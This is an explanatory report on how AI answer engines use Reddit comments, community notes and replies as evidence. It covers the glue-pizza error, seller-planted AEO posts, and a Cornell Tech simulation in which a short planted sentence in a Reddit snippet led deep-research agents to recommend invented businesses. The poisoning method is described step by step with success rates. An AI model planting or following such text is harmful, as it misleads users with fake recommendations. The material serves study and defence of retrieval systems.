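# Should AI answer engines read replies, community notes and comment threads as evidence?

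## What answer engines read, and what crowd corrections are

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web, or a single platform, and writes an answer from what it retrieves, usually with citations. Examples include Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), ChatGPT's search mode, Perplexity, and Grok (the assistant on the social network X). A deep-research agent is an answer engine that runs many searches for one question and writes a long cited report. Both give the reader finished prose, where a search engine would once have given a list of links.

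Much of what answer engines retrieve is user-generated content, meaning text that members of the public can post or edit, such as Reddit comments, replies on X and wiki pages. Some of that content is crowd correction, which is any signal from other users that a post is wrong or incomplete. Examples include a reply pointing out that a "breaking" photo is five years old, or many downvotes. These signals can arrive within minutes of a false claim, but they can also be jokes, partisan attacks or advertising, and an engine that uses them has to handle all of these.

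### From question to cited answer

Suppose a resident asks an answer engine whether the boil-water notice in their town is still in force. A language model first turns the question into several search queries. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners, and gives the example of a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for which the system might search separately for herbicides, chemical-free ways to remove weeds, and ways to prevent them. A search engine then returns a ranked list for each query, and only the top of each list goes further. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds a reranking step, which scores the candidate pages for relevance and credibility. Finally, the model writes an answer from the remaining text and attaches citations. Basing an answer on retrieved text, rather than only on what the model learned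 in training, is called grounding.

Grounding an answer in retrieved pages does not guarantee that every sentence has a citation or that the citations support it. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) uses a formal model in which the engine condenses each page into a summary and writes from the summaries, and any sentence of the answer may have several citations or none. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split the overviews collected between 13 March and 21 April 2026 into 98,020 separate claims and found 11.0% of them unsupported. Mostly the cited pages did not mention the claim, but in 2.7% of cases a cited page contradicted it. The study's software did not read social media pages, which may contain some of the missing support. On the most generous assumption, the unsupported share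 falls to about 5.3%.

An answer engine may see a comment only in a search snippet, the line or two shown with a result, or it may fetch the whole thread. A snippet leaves out the surrounding comments, including any reply explaining that the comment was a joke. A full thread includes those replies, but they may be lost when the engine summarises it.

A comment's author, date and score are even easier to lose. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, lists the fields returned with each search result, which include the address, the title, the content and when the site was last updated. There is no field for who wrote a comment, when they wrote it, or how many people voted it down. The model receives those details only if they are in the page's text and are kept during extraction. In newer versions of the tool, Claude writes code that filters the results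 before they reach the model's context, and this can also remove the details. Because the date field applies to the whole site, an eleven-year-old comment can appear with today's date. An engine that retrieves only a post's text also misses any correction shown beside it, such as a note on X.

Google has restored some of this context for readers. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, it announced in May 2026 that links to public discussions would show a creator's name, handle or community. Those details help a person decide which discussion to open, but the model may not have used them when it wrote the answer.

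### Why engines use this material at all

Part of the reason is commercial. Reddit, a site of topic forums where users post, comment and vote, has licensed its data to OpenAI and Google for a reported $60 to $70 million each, according to Klonick and DiResta's *Invisible Source Skew* (2026). Further deals are not assured. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported on 3 August that Reddit's shares fell 21% after Reddit announced no new ones in its earnings report.

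A licence gives an answer engine access to content, though, without guaranteeing that the engine will use it. Klonick and DiResta cite figures from Promptwatch, a marketing analytics firm, which put Reddit at 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations between 18 July and 7 August 2026 and at 0.52% between 14 and 17 August. The firm's figures deserve some caution, but such a large fall within days is hard to explain by method alone. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why it happened.

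The better reason is that some knowledge exists nowhere else. People on Reddit compare their experiences of chemotherapy and work out together why a dishwasher will not drain. Google tells website owners that a first-hand review offers something a summary of existing pages cannot. Even *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), which is about the danger of open sources, accepts that an answer about a product should draw on reviews by people other than its maker.

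In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms whose domains AI search cites. On 18 of them, new posts appeared with no visible delay or after a review of minutes at most. A neighbour can post that the water company has lifted the notice before the town hall updates its website, but a prankster can post the same claim just as fast.

### How much of the cited web outsiders can change

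Mochizuki and colleagues sorted citations by "content-injection barrier", their term for how hard it is in practice to publish something with a given publisher's authority. Low-barrier sources, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, let users or owners publish freely. News media and companies are medium-barrier sources, and universities and governments are high-barrier sources. Because all the questions concerned political parties in the United States and Japan, they counted the official site of the relevant party separately, as a primary source.

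The researchers put 280 questions to three models, five times each, on 4 September 2025. The paper's introduction gives the low-barrier share as approximately 30% of citations, and later work repeats that number, but it describes only Gemini on American questions, where the share was 30.9%. On Japanese questions, the share was 19.9% for Gemini and 7.2% for OpenAI's model.

The follow-up by Mochizuki and Noguchi, with answers from May 2026, shows an even wider spread. GPT-5 took at most 0.1% of its citations from low-barrier sources in either country, while Gemini took 12.9% in the United States and 17.2% in Japan. Gemini's share fell from 2025, but the drop is not clear evidence of a trend because the questions and the Gemini version had both changed. In Gemini's Japanese answers, low-barrier sources supported only 9.8% of the text, a smaller share than their 17.2% of citations.

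Party politics is a special case because every party publishes its own positions, which engines can cite but do not always. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), a study of four engines during Japan's 2026 election, found that the press supplied 46.4 to 60.9% of citations and independent institutions only 1.4 to 3.0%.

For other subjects, the measurements count different things, which may be why they seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten AI-search platforms in March 2026, and Reddit ranked first on both Google's AI search and Grok. On average, 8.2 of each platform's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. YouTube counts as one of these domains whether the cited video came from a broadcaster or an ordinary user. Over roughly the same weeks, Xu and colleagues counted cited addresses and found that social and video platforms made up 14.2% of those in AI Overviews,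 with Reddit at 0.87%. The same platforms made up 49.9% of the first page of ordinary Google results.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. Half of Liu and colleagues' questions were about products or about experience and opinion, where forums are strong. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sport. In their data, the user-content share ranged from 9.3% for climate and 10.7% for health to 27.4% for cars and 28.9% for beauty and fashion. The share also depends on how user content is defined. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) puts it at 12.1% of citations for Google's Gemini Deep Research, but counts Wikipedia as user content, which Xu and colleagues do not. A single percentage for "AI search" is therefore nearly meaningless without the engine, the topic and the date.

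### Notes, replies and votes

Most user-generated content doesn't correct anything. Corrections come in three kinds, which differ in what happens to a contribution before readers see it.

A Community Note on X is a short, sourced correction that a contributor writes under someone else's post. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X checks this with a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement across camps rather than the number of votes. A note that passes has "helpful status". Most notes never pass and stay at "Needs More Ratings", so the public sees only a selected minority.

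No such rule applies to replies and comments, though moderators may delete some. They are useful because they can support a claim with a link, a date or a photograph of the notice on the water company's door, and an engine can follow the link and check. But anyone can write one, in any tone, and a sarcastic comment can use the same words as a sincere one.

Votes and dislikes come without reasons. A downvote may mean that a comment is false, or that it is rude, off topic or unwelcome in that forum. An engine that receives votes can count them, but it cannot check the reasons behind them.

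### Proof, tip or report

The same comment can do three different jobs in an answer. Take a reply that reads "they lifted the notice yesterday".

An engine may use the reply as proof of a fact and tell the resident that the tap water is safe to drink. That answer is correct only if an unknown person was right. The engine may instead use the reply as a tip that something needs checking, run another search, find the water company's own page, and answer from that. If the reply was wrong, the engine has wasted only one search. Or it may use the reply to report what people say or have experienced, as in "several residents write that their water still smells of chlorine". This sentence can be accurate even if the water is safe, because it describes what residents wrote. It is wrong if the residents do not exist, or if the engine turns two of them into "most people in town".

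Problems tend to start when answer engines treat material fit for a report or a tip as proof. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a July 2026 risk assessment from the American children's-media nonprofit, found that Google's AI features gave forum and social posts the same authority as medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. A patient's account of a side effect is good evidence that one patient felt it, but little evidence of how often the drug causes it.

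### How much a signal is worth

How far a correction should move an engine depends on how much more often it appears under false claims than under true ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

**likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the claim is false) ÷ P(signal, if the claim is true)**

Updating on a signal means multiplying the odds that the claim is false by the signal's likelihood ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes those odds.

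In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 posts are false. Replies saying "this is false" appear under 60 of the false posts (60%) and 180 of the true ones (20%), so they are three times as likely under a false post, a ratio of 3. That ratio raises the odds that a post is false from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25% (60 of the 240 posts with such a reply). The reply more than doubles the chance that the post is false, but three out of four such posts are still true, so it is a useful hint but very weak proof. A signal with a ratio of 50 would raise the probability from 10% to about 85%.

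Several corrections should be stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Two independent replies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply to 9 and turn odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 9, an even chance. But contributors copy one another, and if the second person only repeated the first, the odds stay at 3 to 9. Fifty replies that all trace to one screenshot are worth roughly one reply, and an engine that receives them without dates or thread order has little means of detecting their shared source.

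A signal also weakens when it is easy to forge, because a forger can attach it to true claims as easily as to false ones. In the example, someone trying to discredit accurate posts could put "this is false" under 60% of them too, and the ratio would drop from 3:1 to 1:1. Liu and colleagues rated 15 of their 22 platforms as low or medium in difficulty both for opening an account and for posting. Reddit was not among the 15. An email address is enough to open an account there, but communities ask for karma (a score that users earn from other people's votes) and are strict about deleting posts.

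Finally, contributors may have a stake, which weakens corrections as evidence even when every account is genuine. A person who gains from a correction will post it whether or not the claim is false, which raises the bottom of the ratio. They will also keep quiet about false claims that suit them, which lowers the top. By October 2025, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore*, companies including Sonos, GM and Spotify had gone onto Reddit to correct the record, answer customers or win over influential users, and brands were opening accounts there to feed AI chatbots. Sonos may well be right about its own speakers, but it has no reason to correct false praise of them as it would a false complaint.

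## Reddit comments in AI answers, from the glue joke to planted advertising

In May 2024 Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and people soon began sharing its worst answers. The most famous was advice to put glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, which came from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* collected others, including gasoline in spaghetti and a count of only 17 white American presidents.

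Two years later, Reddit's volunteer moderators were dealing with companies that planted comments that looked like sincere advice, hoping AI systems would repeat them.

### Why the glue got through

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, gave the company's explanation in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, at the end of that month. She wrote that AI Overviews seldom make things up because, unlike a chatbot answering from its training, they show only information that top search results back up. When they do go wrong, she wrote, the usual cause is a misread question, a misread "nuance of language on the web", or a shortage of good pages.

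By that account, the glue answer did what Google had designed the system to do. A Reddit user had recommended glue, and the overview repeated the recommendation. Grounding can keep an engine from inventing a source, but it does not help when the source is a joke.

Google blamed the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". It did not name the forum, but 9to5Google identified it as Reddit. Google gave a different explanation for another famous answer, to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked that before, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously, which Google calls a data void. There was, however, a piece of satire on the subject, which a geological software company had republished on its website. A rule against Reddit would not have stopped that answer, and a rule favouring specialist publishers might have made the problem worse.

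Google said it made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, cut back on satire and humour, and limited user-generated content "in responses that could offer misleading advice". It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions.

The limit on user content is hard to apply because Google's systems have to identify in advance which answers could mislead, and a question about cheese can seem harmless. Reid gave no figures for how well the new limits worked. Reid's post did report that AI Overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so a wrong answer need not break them. On accuracy, Reid said only that AI Overviews were on a par with featured snippets,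 the extracts that Google's search page already showed.

### Forum content in Google's answers in 2026

Google now shows forum comments separately, in previews of public discussions that it announced in May 2026. The previews sometimes appear under the heading "Expert Advice" and sometimes under titles such as "Community Perspectives", according to MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026). Someone who asks how to photograph the northern lights might see a quotation about exposure time from a photography forum.

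Quoting a poster by name presents the comment as one person's report, which is safer than blending it into the answer. The glue joke would have done less damage if the answer had shown the poster's username. But "Expert Advice" is an odd heading for a stranger's comment. MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* criticized Google for not explaining how it identifies an expert, beyond suggesting that someone who has visited a place or attended an event may qualify.

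In August 2026, Google spokesperson Jennifer Kutz told Mia Sato, for The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*, that Reddit "gets no special preference" in ranking and that Google designs its systems to detect whether user content is helpful or poor. In November, Google published a document about attribution and factuality in its AI features. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the document covers how Google chooses the links it shows in those features.

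Meanwhile, Reddit has become less prominent in Google's ordinary results. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports that a December 2024 analysis found Reddit in 97.5% of product-review queries. *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 the site was ranking for fewer and fewer queries and getting fewer visits from Google, and that its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had admitted this on an earnings call. AI Overviews rely on Google's ranking systems, so they may also be drawing on Reddit less, though a fall in ordinary rankings does not prove it.

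### How sellers used r/biohackers

Answer engine optimization (AEO), which marketers also call generative engine optimization, means writing or planting content so that AI systems will retrieve and repeat it. 404 Media found that one company, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents" that publish blog content and Reddit posts for this purpose.

The best-documented case on Reddit concerns r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* puts its membership at roughly 830,000. In late May 2026 the forum's moderators announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported on 3 June that the moderators said companies selling these products were using the forum for AEO. Peptides are short chains of amino acids.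 Some are well-studied drugs, such as insulin, but sellers also offer compounds for muscle growth or anti-ageing that researchers have tested only in animals.

The simplest kind of seeding is old. Someone from the company, or someone it pays, joins a discussion and recommends the product. One moderator was fairly relaxed about this and told 404 Media that such marketing had always existed. The method that worried the moderator more, as PPC Land relates, took several steps:

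1. An agency works out which kinds of prompt and thread AI systems favour.
2. An account posts a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves its hype. Nearly everyone on the forum has an opinion, so the thread fills up with real replies.
3. Other accounts work the client's brand name into the discussion at chosen points.

Most people in such a thread may be honest, and their replies make it worth retrieving. The accounts that add the brand name may not look suspicious. Their operators first "warm them up" by posting on unrelated subjects, and some campaigns pay real people to write.

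The broad question is also useful because it can resemble what someone might type into a chatbot. Hal Triedman, who worked with Zhang and Shmatikov on their study of deep-research agents, said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that models often treat similarity to the question as a stand-in for accuracy. In their experiment, 13 words of retrieved text were often enough to change the output.

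### A thread about cholesterol

After the ban, the r/biohackers moderator sent 404 Media an example, a thread called "LDL Still High on Reta + low carb diet". LDL is a form of cholesterol, and "Reta" is retatrutide, a weight-loss peptide. The poster seemed to be an ordinary user asking for advice, and included screenshots from an app. After people commented, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, PepPal Peptide Dose Tracker, saying that people kept asking about it.

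The moderator believed that PepPal's makers had staged the whole thread, using bots to post comments in a planned sequence, and eventually deleted it.

Before the edit, the thread contained little for a moderator to remove. Afterward, an engine fetching the page would retrieve a health question and a lively discussion with a product link at the top, and might not detect that the link was added last. But the edit proves very little by itself, since an honest user whose readers kept asking about an app would do the same. The suspicion rests mainly on the pattern of comments, which 404 Media reports on the moderator's word, without independent evidence.

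The moderators' account also doesn't show that peptide sellers changed any particular answer from ChatGPT or Google, because the moderators saw only what was posted in the forum and inferred its purpose.

There is better evidence that the method can work, though it comes from people who sell it. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM places content on Reddit for brands, said that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day of being posted, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) reports that OtterlyAI, a company that tracks brands' visibility in AI search, built four forums of its own on Reddit for a 60-day experiment. By the company's own count, its 240 posts earned 474 AI citations. Reddit then removed all four forums for content manipulation, and the citations disappeared. The removal is the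 more credible part of this account, because a marketing firm has much less reason to invent it than to exaggerate its successes.

### What the ban cost members

The r/biohackers ban still lets members discuss peptides and hormones, but only in a weekly "megathread", a single thread that everyone shares. Many of the people affected had nothing to do with AEO. Women going through menopause use hormone therapy, as do transgender people. A member with a question about side effects can no longer post it as a separate thread with its own title, where people with the same problem could find it months later.

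The moderators knew they were restricting innocent people. One told 404 Media that the risk of over-moderation was "very real". But they had already tried many ways of using Reddit's tools, and they feared physical harm, especially to teenagers asking about compounds to make them taller.

The ban may also have made the forum a worse source for answer engines. PPC Land points out that moderators cannot control what AI systems have already taken from older threads. Those threads date from when sellers were planting posts in the forum, while honest new reports now go into megathreads that mix many questions. An engine searching for a specific peptide could easily retrieve the older threads.

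Other forums have tried less drastic measures. After moderators of r/indieheads, a music forum, found four accounts that they believed secretly belonged to record labels, they set up a verification scheme so that labels could take part openly. Dozens have joined, according to The Verge. On r/SkincareAddiction, moderators automatically filter the names of brands they have caught advertising secretly. This also has a downside, as Maya Adivi, one of the moderators, has become more suspicious of small brands in general, although the forum used to help unknown ones find customers.

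### Reddit's defence

Reddit says manipulation is nothing new. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had been a leader in detecting fake accounts and manipulated content for 20 years, and added that answer engine optimization (AEO) can backfire when users can tell a post isn't authentic.

On 6 July 2026 Reddit announced that it was using large language models to catch subtler coordinated campaigns and looking for suspicious signs from the moment someone creates an account. It reported catching 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day and blocking 23 million views of spam. It also requires automated accounts that look "fishy" to verify that a human is behind them. According to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026), Reddit has put an [App] label on permitted bots since April, when it said it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day.

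Reddit said users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026, but reports differ on which earlier period it was compared with. The Star reported a drop from the same period a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reported a drop from the previous three months.

The daily total of 25,000 is small for a site of Reddit's size. Users made 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025, or about 12 million a day, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post by ailewu, a member of Reddit's safety policy team. Reddit was therefore catching roughly one item of spam for every 480 posts and comments. This could mean that spam is rare, or that Reddit misses most of it. The number caught can't show which, because it excludes spam that gets past the filters, and those were the posts that r/biohackers worried about.

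Much of Reddit's 20 years of experience also belongs to its volunteers. Community moderators made more than 52% of all post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, The Star reports. They often catch advertisers by reading an account's history. On r/SkincareAddiction, a user called Primary-Taro4254 praised a skin spray made by Honeydew Labs in what looked like a friendly, slightly hesitant comment. The account's history showed similar praise in other threads, including some about unrelated products. A member warned the forum, and the moderators took action against the account. The Verge could not establish who ran the account, and Honeydew Labs did not respond to its questions.

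Yet Reddit now lets users hide their posting history. PPC Land reports that moderators noticed bot farms exploiting this in 2025. Reddit's own systems can still access the hidden posts, but volunteer moderators have lost one of their best ways to check accounts.

Reddit and the r/biohackers moderators may both be describing their experience accurately. Automated filters work well on spam that arrives in bulk from new accounts, but a campaign that uses a few paid people with believable histories shows far fewer of the signs they detect. In its remark about AEO backfiring, Reddit also assumes that the advertiser needs to win over the forum's readers. If the advertiser is trying to reach an answer engine, the thread needs to be popular, but the comment naming the brand may only need to stay up.

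### Remedies for jokes and for planted text

In the glue answer, Google mistook a joke for advice. The joker was not trying to fool Google, and a person browsing the thread could see that the advice was absurd. An engine can avoid such mistakes by fetching the whole thread, checking whether a comment is serious and comparing the advice with a cookery site. Better language models also help, because the comment's text contains the warning sign, a recommendation to eat glue.

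Planted advertising has no such sign. A satisfied customer would also write "I've been using this spray and I like it," so no reader could tell the difference from the words alone. Tingwei Zhang, who worked on the study with Triedman, made this point to 404 Media about restaurant recommendations, which moderators can hardly forbid. Fetching the surrounding replies helps little if the same agency wrote some of them. A second Reddit thread is also poor corroboration, because the seller could have planted a comment there too.

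The useful evidence is who posted, when, what else they have written and whether they later edited the post. Reddit has this information and answer engines often don't, so Reddit must either remove planted text or share more of the information with the engines. Reddit has taken down some of the ReachLLM posts that ChatGPT cited, but Ahmed keeps publishing new ones so that there is always something to cite. This tactic would be less profitable if engines waited a week or two before using a new product recommendation, then checked that the post was still up. That delay wouldn't work for urgent news, such as a burst water main.

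Naming the source works well for jokes, because a reader who sees "A Reddit user suggests glue" can recognize the joke and ignore it. It works badly for advertising, since "A Reddit user recommends Honeydew Labs" still gives the seller a mention. Some marketing specialists told The Verge that a mention is now enough, even without a link.

Some marketers expect the engines to solve the problem by giving Reddit less weight. Manic (2026), in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, predicts that planted posts will lose much of their value, as bought links did after Google's Penguin update. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because Google could ignore a bought link and still judge the page by its content. When a forum post recommends a product, the content itself is in doubt, and giving all such posts less weight would also penalize honest customers. Advertisers also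 adapt their posts to get past new filters, which was not a concern with the eleven-year-old glue joke.

### Questions that forums answer best

Answer engines would lose useful information if they gave less weight to all comments. A gym's website gives the official procedure for cancelling a membership, but former members know whether anyone answers the phone, what to say to get past the sales desk and whether the payments stop. The gym has little reason to publish any of that. A professional reviewer may have had a washing machine for two weeks, while its owners can describe how it runs in its third year.

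Google called forums "often a great source of authentic, first-hand information" in the same post that explained the glue answer. People had been adding "reddit" to their searches for years to avoid pages that existed only to rank well. Huffman argues that pseudonyms make people more honest. He has a business to defend, but it is plausible that people describe a debt or an embarrassing side effect more frankly without their real name attached.

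But sellers care about many of the same questions. Reddit told The Verge that roughly 40% of its discussions are commercial. The risk varies a good deal with the kind of claim. Instructions for cancelling a membership are fairly safe, because few people profit from inventing them and a reader soon finds out whether they work. A claim that a peptide lowered someone's cholesterol is much riskier, because a seller gains from it directly and even a truthful user cannot know whether the peptide, diet or chance was responsible. Reports about household products fall in between. Ten comments describing the same leaking hose are good evidence that it leaks, provided they come from ten different owners.

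## An experiment in which one comment changed many AI reports

The moderators of r/biohackers could see what sellers posted but not how AI systems used it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, of Cornell Tech, tested this in a simulation. They added a promotional sentence of about 13 words to a page that deep-research agents often retrieve, typically a Reddit thread. They then counted how many of the agents' reports named a business or product that does not exist. When they altered one page per topic, 22 to 37% of the reports named one.

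Press coverage from June 2026 describes an earlier draft in which some figures were higher than the current ones. 404 Media reported that nearly a quarter of the agents' citations came from user-generated sites. Zhang and colleagues now give 17 to 19% for the three agents on which they ran the full experiment.

### How the simulation worked

The three agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are open-source research systems, so the researchers could see and change what the agents received. STORM investigates the question from three perspectives. Co-STORM runs a conversation between several AI "experts" and adds whatever they cite to a shared knowledge base for the final report. OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and uses only the three most similar passages for each section. All three agents used Google search results, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the reports.

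The researchers began with 230 questions on subjects where people rely on forums and false advice could do harm. They reworded these with another model and filled in places and products, which produced 4,334 questions. From these they drew 11 topics with 176 questions. The topics include cancelling Xfinity internet service, brunch in Detroit, which cryptocurrency to buy, and whether a Roomba or a Dyson is the better vacuum. These questions favour an attacker, and the researchers do not present them as a sample of what people generally ask.

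The agents first answered the questions normally while the researchers recorded which pages the searches returned. For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-generated page that appeared most often. They then ran the questions again with a program called GeoStorm between the agent and the search service. If the chosen page appeared, GeoStorm added the promotional sentence to its search snippet, which is normally about 25 words long. Otherwise it changed nothing. The researchers posted nothing online because they considered it unethical to put false recommendations where real people might find them.

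The invented restaurant for Mexican food near Austin was Sol Azteca. According to 404 Media, the researchers attached this sentence to a thread on r/austinfood: "For the best Mexican food near Austin, choose Sol Azteca for authentic ..." The resulting report described Sol Azteca as highly recommended for authentic Mexican food in the area and linked to the Reddit thread.

The sentence only makes a claim. Comments can also carry hidden instructions to the model, but that is a separate kind of attack. Attaching the sentence to an existing page saves the attacker a good deal of work, because a page such as a popular Reddit thread already ranks well. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that someone who publishes a new page has to get it retrieved without knowing the user's question or how the agent will rewrite it.

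### How often the same pages came back

In the unaltered runs, user-generated content made up 16.7% of the URLs Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. Reddit supplied more than half of it in each case. The true share is probably higher, because Zhang and colleagues counted only eight platforms: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. Their sample reports also used sites they didn't count. Several about cancelling Xfinity cite the company's customer forum, and one about roadside assistance lists a Yelp page.

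User content is more useful to an attacker when different questions lead to the same pages. The researchers found many such recurring pages, meaning pages that an agent retrieved for at least two questions on the same topic. STORM had 163, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40, and each agent had recurring pages in at least 10 of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for all 11 questions in its topic. A comment on a recurring page can reach people who word their questions in ways the commenter never thought of. It can also reach users of different agents, since STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common.

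### Why citations do not show what an agent read

Zhang and colleagues also put the 176 questions to two commercial products, without altering anything. Gemini Deep Research took 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%) from the eight platforms, while OpenAI Deep Research took three of 748 (0.4%). Gemini also cited some pages for more than one question, including a YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited for 19.

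The experiment doesn't establish that OpenAI's agent is nearly immune, because the researchers could see only what these products cited, and an agent can take an idea from one page and cite another. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), a study of about 14,000 conversations, found that Perplexity's Sonar model visited around ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed almost no gap between pages visited and pages cited in the same data, but apparently only because its logs left out pages that it had read and not cited.

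Data from search marketers suggests that the gap between pages retrieved and pages cited is especially wide for Reddit. Linehan (2026), in *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, reports that ChatGPT received over 16 million results through a separate Reddit feed and cited 1.93% of them. DEJAN's *No, AI doesn't prefer Reddit. Search does* reports that OpenAI's models cited 0.61% of 491,024 retrieved Reddit pages. Linehan concludes that ChatGPT learns from Reddit and credits other sources, but the data don't establish this because, as Linehan also notes, ChatGPT may have rejected many of these pages based on their titles without opening them. The number of pages an agent read lies somewhere between the number it retrieved and the number it cited, which is a very wide range for Reddit.

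OpenAI's 0.4% may also depend on how the researchers accessed the product. AI Productivity's *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers* describes a study by Anthony Lee in which ChatGPT and Perplexity never cited Reddit when Lee asked them 120 product questions through their developer interfaces. In a browser, Reddit appeared in 17 to 44% of responses. This account is second-hand, but the Cornell team named the developer versions of both products, so the 0.4% may not apply to people using the ordinary app.

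### Exposure and mention

For the three open agents, Zhang and colleagues could follow the added sentence all the way to the report. Two things had to happen. The search had to return the altered page, which they call exposure, and the agent then had to name the invented entity in its report. The overall success rate is therefore a product:

**share of reports naming the entity = exposure × mention given exposure**

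The formula would generally need another term for reports that name the entity without any exposure. That term is zero here because nobody had heard of Sol Azteca. With a real restaurant, the researchers would have had to subtract the reports that recommended it anyway.

| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Share of all reports naming the entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
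| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Out of every 100 STORM reports, about 76 had the altered page among their search results, and 37 of those named the entity. The range of 38 to 51% is the success rate among reports whose search results included the page, not among all reports.

Even the last column may be slightly too high as an average over all 176 questions. STORM's 37.1% doesn't match any whole number of reports out of 176, but it does match 53 out of 143, so the totals probably leave some questions out. If those questions had no suitable page to alter, including them would lower the rate.

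Zhang and colleagues call exposure the bottleneck. That is right for citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it turned up. For mentions, however, the mention rate given exposure was lower than the exposure rate in all three agents. The results of altering more pages show that both rates matter. With three altered pages per topic, the entity appeared in 40.9% of Co-STORM's reports, 45.8% of STORM's and 32.8% of OmniThink's. When the researchers altered every page from a subreddit, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its mention rate given exposure fell to 23.1%. The entity therefore appeared in 20.0% of OmniThink's reports, slightly fewer than when a single well-chosen page was altered.

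The length of the text affects whether a report names the invented service much more than whether it cites the page. In a separate test on the Xfinity topic, Co-STORM cited the page every time when the text was eight words long, but only 15% of the exposed reports named the invented cancellation service. With about 21 words, all of them did.

That test also shows roughly how noisy the results are. With text of about 13 words, Co-STORM named the service in 72% of exposed reports, compared with 41% on the same topic in the main experiment. The overall pattern is fairly reliable, but the percentage for a single topic is often based on a dozen or so reports and could easily have been different.

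### Why topics differed

Exposure was highest on topics where people swap advice on forums. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling Xfinity but only one about weight-loss supplements, where health authorities and other professional sites seem to fill the results. The two supplement topics had almost no exposure, so the researchers learned very little about how the agents would have treated a planted recommendation there.

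When the page had turned up, STORM named a made-up roadside assistance company in every report, and Co-STORM named it in two-thirds. BananaCoin, an invented cryptocurrency, appeared in 30% of Co-STORM's exposed reports and none of STORM's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an unknown towing firm fits naturally into a list of local alternatives, while the model treats an unknown coin as dubious.

A larger experiment gives some support for this. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, replaced real brand names with fake ones in stored search results for 225 products and services, then asked 12 models for recommendations. With the top three results altered, the models recommended a fake phone or computer 23% of the time and a fake restaurant 82% of the time. They recommended fakes less often in categories where their answers agreed more about the real brands before they saw any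 search results (a correlation of −0.65). A model can learn the main phone makers but not every restaurant in Austin, so an unfamiliar restaurant name is not a sign that something is wrong.

The comparison between a Roomba and a Dyson was also hard to exploit. The invented product appeared in only 14 to 18% of exposed reports from the two agents that produced any. This may have less to do with knowledge than with the question, since asking which of two vacuum cleaners is better leaves little room for a third.

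### Reading the whole thread

In the main experiment, the agents saw only snippets because Reddit blocks the simple page requests they use. A commercial agent with better access might read the whole thread, where the planted comment would be one among many. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fetched complete threads from an archive and added a longer text of about 130 words at the end. This text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

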